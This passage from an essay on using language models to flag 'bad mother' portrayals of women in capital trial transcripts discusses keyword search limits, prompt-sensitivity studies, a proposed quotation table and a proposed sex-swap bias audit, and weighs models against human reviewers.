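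Anyone with the transcripts could repeat this search and get the same hits. A footnote lists the search words, so a sceptical prosecutor can object to a particular word, which nobody can do with LEGAL-BERT's 110 million parameters.

A keyword search can miss degrading remarks. Neither "thong" nor "slut" is on the list, so a search alone would find the worst remarks in Brenda Andrew's trial only if a listed word appeared nearby. In the Ohio trial of Donna Roberts, a prosecutor suggested that jurors wear "latex gloves" to handle her letters to her boyfriend, a crude insinuation that contains no keyword. Greenfield and Babcock also read the closing arguments, which is one way to catch such remarks. They acknowledge that they have underestimated how common this material is, and that a written record omits gesture and tone.

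A keyword search for attacks on mothers would do worse. "Mother" and "child" appear throughout these trials, so a researcher would have to try more specific terms, such as "neglect-" and "abandon-". Those would return the defence lawyer's account of the defendant's violent parents, which also misled the Cornell classifier, but would miss the prosecutor's list of where the defendant's children had ended up, which the lawyers did consider an attack. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) write in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that keyword counts are easy to replicate but usually capture less of the idea the researcher wants to measure.

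### When the instructions change the answer

A language model can recognise an insinuation that contains no telltale word, but its answer may depend on the wording of the request. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, tested six open models on four tasks of labelling political texts. They scored the models with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. On a task about climate change in European Parliament speeches, Llama 3.1 scored 0.57 with a standard prompt, 0.23 when told it was an expert political scientist, and 0.64 when asked to reason step by step. But asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered DeepSeek R1's score from 0.71 to 0.47 on a task about economic news.

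*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) found in tests on business texts that the choice of model, the wording of the prompt and similar decisions could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points. On this evidence, lawyers can't assume that it helps to tell the model it is an experienced capital defender, as many would probably do at the start of a prompt.

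Longer instructions are not reliably better either. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash with various combinations of definitions, notes and worked examples. Most of the improvement came from the first addition, and further ones sometimes reduced accuracy. The models could also give different answers to an identical prompt, even with the randomness setting at zero. These results concern instructions, so they don't count against giving the model, or the lawyer, more of the surrounding testimony.

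Most of those models are now old. Nakamura and colleagues compared 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, with three human readers on texts from 14 political science studies. All but the oldest model agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with each other. Small changes to the prompt had the most effect on texts that the human readers disagreed about. Readers are likely to disagree about a label like "bad mother" too, so a model's answer could depend on how the prompt is worded.

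Clearer rules can help both people and models. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one task, agreement among the humans rose from 0.27 to 0.64 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and several of the recent models improved to a similar level. In *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions*, Knap, Kvapilíková and colleagues (2026) used a recent model, gpt-5.6-terra, to extract details from 200 Slovak drink-driving judgments. After legal researchers revised the instructions, the share of correct values rose from 52% to 70%, but for the reason police had checked the driver, it fell from 22% to 16%. Repeated runs also agreed with each other more than with the correct answers, so asking a model the same question five times is a poor test of whether it is right.

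McLaren and colleagues recommend fixing the instructions before testing a model, comparing its labels with a human-coded sample, and keeping back a second sample that nobody has used to adjust the prompt. They also want researchers to publish the prompt, the model version and the settings. It also helps to fix the pass mark in advance. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), the researchers decided before seeing any scores that a model's agreement with the human answers had to come within 0.05 of the agreement between two human coders. The model gpt-5.6-luna-pro passed on ten of twelve fields. A weakness of this rule for parenting characterisations is that the pass mark is low if the human coders seldom agree.

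Nakamura and colleagues also advise against forcing an unclear text into a category. They suggest reporting a range instead of a single figure, counting every ambiguous text as a "no" for the lower end and as a "yes" for the upper end. The Cornell lawyers accepted eight of their 26 disputed bad-mother passages and were undecided on five, so by this method between 31% and 50% of the passages portrayed the defendant as a bad mother.

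### A proposed output format

The format below is a proposal and would need testing on real transcripts. The model would report what people said about the care of children, and nobody would ask it what kind of mother the defendant was.

Suppose that a woman named Carol is on trial and her sister testifies in the penalty phase about their childhood. The prosecutor asks, "She left the little ones alone at night, didn't she?" The sister answers, "Mom did. Most weekends." The prosecutor remarks, "So nobody in that house was much of a mother," and the judge sustains an objection. The sister then says, "She did what she could." Given only these lines, the model should produce something like this:

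| Quotation | Speaker | Person described | Assertion or question | Fact or evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She left the little ones alone at night, didn't she?" | Prosecutor | Cannot tell | Question | Fact |
| "Mom did. Most weekends." | Carol's sister | Carol's mother | Assertion | Fact |
| "So nobody in that house was much of a mother." | Prosecutor | Cannot tell | Assertion | Evaluation |
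| "She did what she could." | Carol's sister | Cannot tell | Assertion | Evaluation |

"Fact" here means a claim that could be checked, even if it is false. In the first row, the prosecutor may have meant Carol or her mother. If the prosecutor meant Carol, the sister was correcting the question, and if not, she was confirming it. Either way, the sister accused only their mother. An ordinary summary might say that the sister described children left alone at night in a house without a proper mother. That would hide the correction, if there was one, and repeat a remark that the judge had ruled out. A working version should therefore also give the page number and any ruling.

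A model's answer is easier to check if the model first copies the quotation it relies on. Knap and colleagues had their model copy the relevant words, then matched them to the original judgment before asking the model for a category. A simple program can confirm that a quotation appears in the transcript, but not that the model has named the right speaker.

Knap and colleagues also found that the instructions must specify which inferences a model may draw, such as whether it may assume that a driver's licence was valid if the judgment mentions no problem with it. In a capital case, a model might similarly infer that nobody was looking after the children because no witness said who was. The instructions should forbid that inference and require the model to answer "cannot tell".

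A model could overuse this answer, since a model that always gave it would never make a false accusation. Reviewers would need to compare how often the model gives it with how often careful people do after reading the same pages. The format also doesn't correct a one-sided request. A prosecutor could ask for every missed school day and receive an accurate table of only those days, so the request should cover all the evidence about the children's care, whether it helps or hurts the defendant.

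### A proposed swap audit

Researchers could test a model that uses this format on a few hundred passages, keeping the testimony the same and changing the defendant's sex, the charge and the speaker labels one at a time. The two GPT-3.5 prompts about a murdered colleague and a murdered daughter are a small precedent for this.

To vary the defendant's sex, the researchers would change Carol to a man, her mother to a father and her sister to a brother. If they changed only Carol, "he" could mean only the defendant, while "she" in the original version could mean any of three women, and the model might make fewer mistakes about men simply because the passage was easier. The entries in the table should stay the same apart from the swapped words. If the model named the defendant where the right answer was "cannot tell", and did so more often when the defendant was a mother than when the defendant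 was a father, that would be evidence of bias.

If the researchers also asked the model whether a passage portrays the defendant as a bad parent, a difference between its answers for the male and female versions would be harder to interpret. "She now goes and has another baby" may well sound more contemptuous than the same sentence about a man, and a model that rated it that way would be describing the courtroom accurately. Lawyers should read both versions too, so that the researchers can compare the difference in the model's answers with the difference in the lawyers'.

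Changing the charge should not affect any entry in the table. If "cannot tell" became "the defendant" when the victim changed from a colleague to a daughter, the model would be using the accusation to fill a gap in the evidence. Only the answer to a separate question about relevance could properly change with the charge.

To test the speaker labels, the researchers would swap "prosecutor" and "defence lawyer" on lines that either might say. Only the speaker column should change. A model that treated a claim as fact when the prosecutor made it, but as evaluation when the defence did, would be favouring one side. If the speaker column stayed the same, the model would be inferring the speaker from the content instead of the label, which is a separate but serious error.

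Because models sometimes give different answers to the same passage, the researchers would also have to run the unaltered passages several times. Suppose that swapping the sex changes the answer on 24 of 200 passages, well above the number that change between identical runs. If the model is harsher on the mother in 20 of them and harsher on the father in four, chance alone would produce a split that uneven in fewer than two of every thousand audits. If the split is 12 and 12, the model is unreliable but shows no sign of favouring either sex.

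### Are human readers any better?

The objection that human review is slow and that people are biased too has some force. The graduate assistants in the audit were slow and still missed relevant passages. In *The Judge Variable* (2025), a study of child custody rulings, a model was more accurate overall than the human annotators, who often lost track of the people involved and of earlier decisions. A current model may well fill in the speaker column better than a tired law student would.

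The process is slow partly because of where people spend their time. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), six models labelled remarks from tutoring sessions. Experts then labelled some of the cases on which the models disagreed most and gave their reasons, and a model used their answers to rewrite the labelling instructions. Labels produced with the new instructions matched the experts' 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for instructions that experts had spent six months developing. The extra work took a few hours.

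But more than a third of the labels were still wrong, and this method can't find a mistake that all the models share. If every model wrongly links "she" to the defendant, the models don't disagree, so the passage isn't sent to an expert. A lawyer using the method on a trial would also have to read some passages on which the models agreed.

Bias among reviewers is a good reason to have more than one, ideally including a former prosecutor and a defence lawyer who work separately before comparing notes. It is a weaker reason to replace them with a model, because a single model may repeat the same mistake in all 48 transcripts, whereas different people tend to make different ones. A lawyer who calls a remark an attack on the defendant can also be asked to defend that view, and takes responsibility for it. Camuffo and colleagues recommend against using model labels to assess individuals when the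 legal consequences are serious, except as advice under strict human oversight. They recommend the same for concepts on which experts genuinely disagree, and "bad mother" falls into both categories.

Oversight will achieve little if the reviewer approves whatever the model suggests. But in many cases the alternative to a model is no review at all. A public defender with no time to read 3,000 pages could reasonably prefer a search that finds half of the prosecutor's remarks to no search, provided nobody assumes the unflagged pages contain none.
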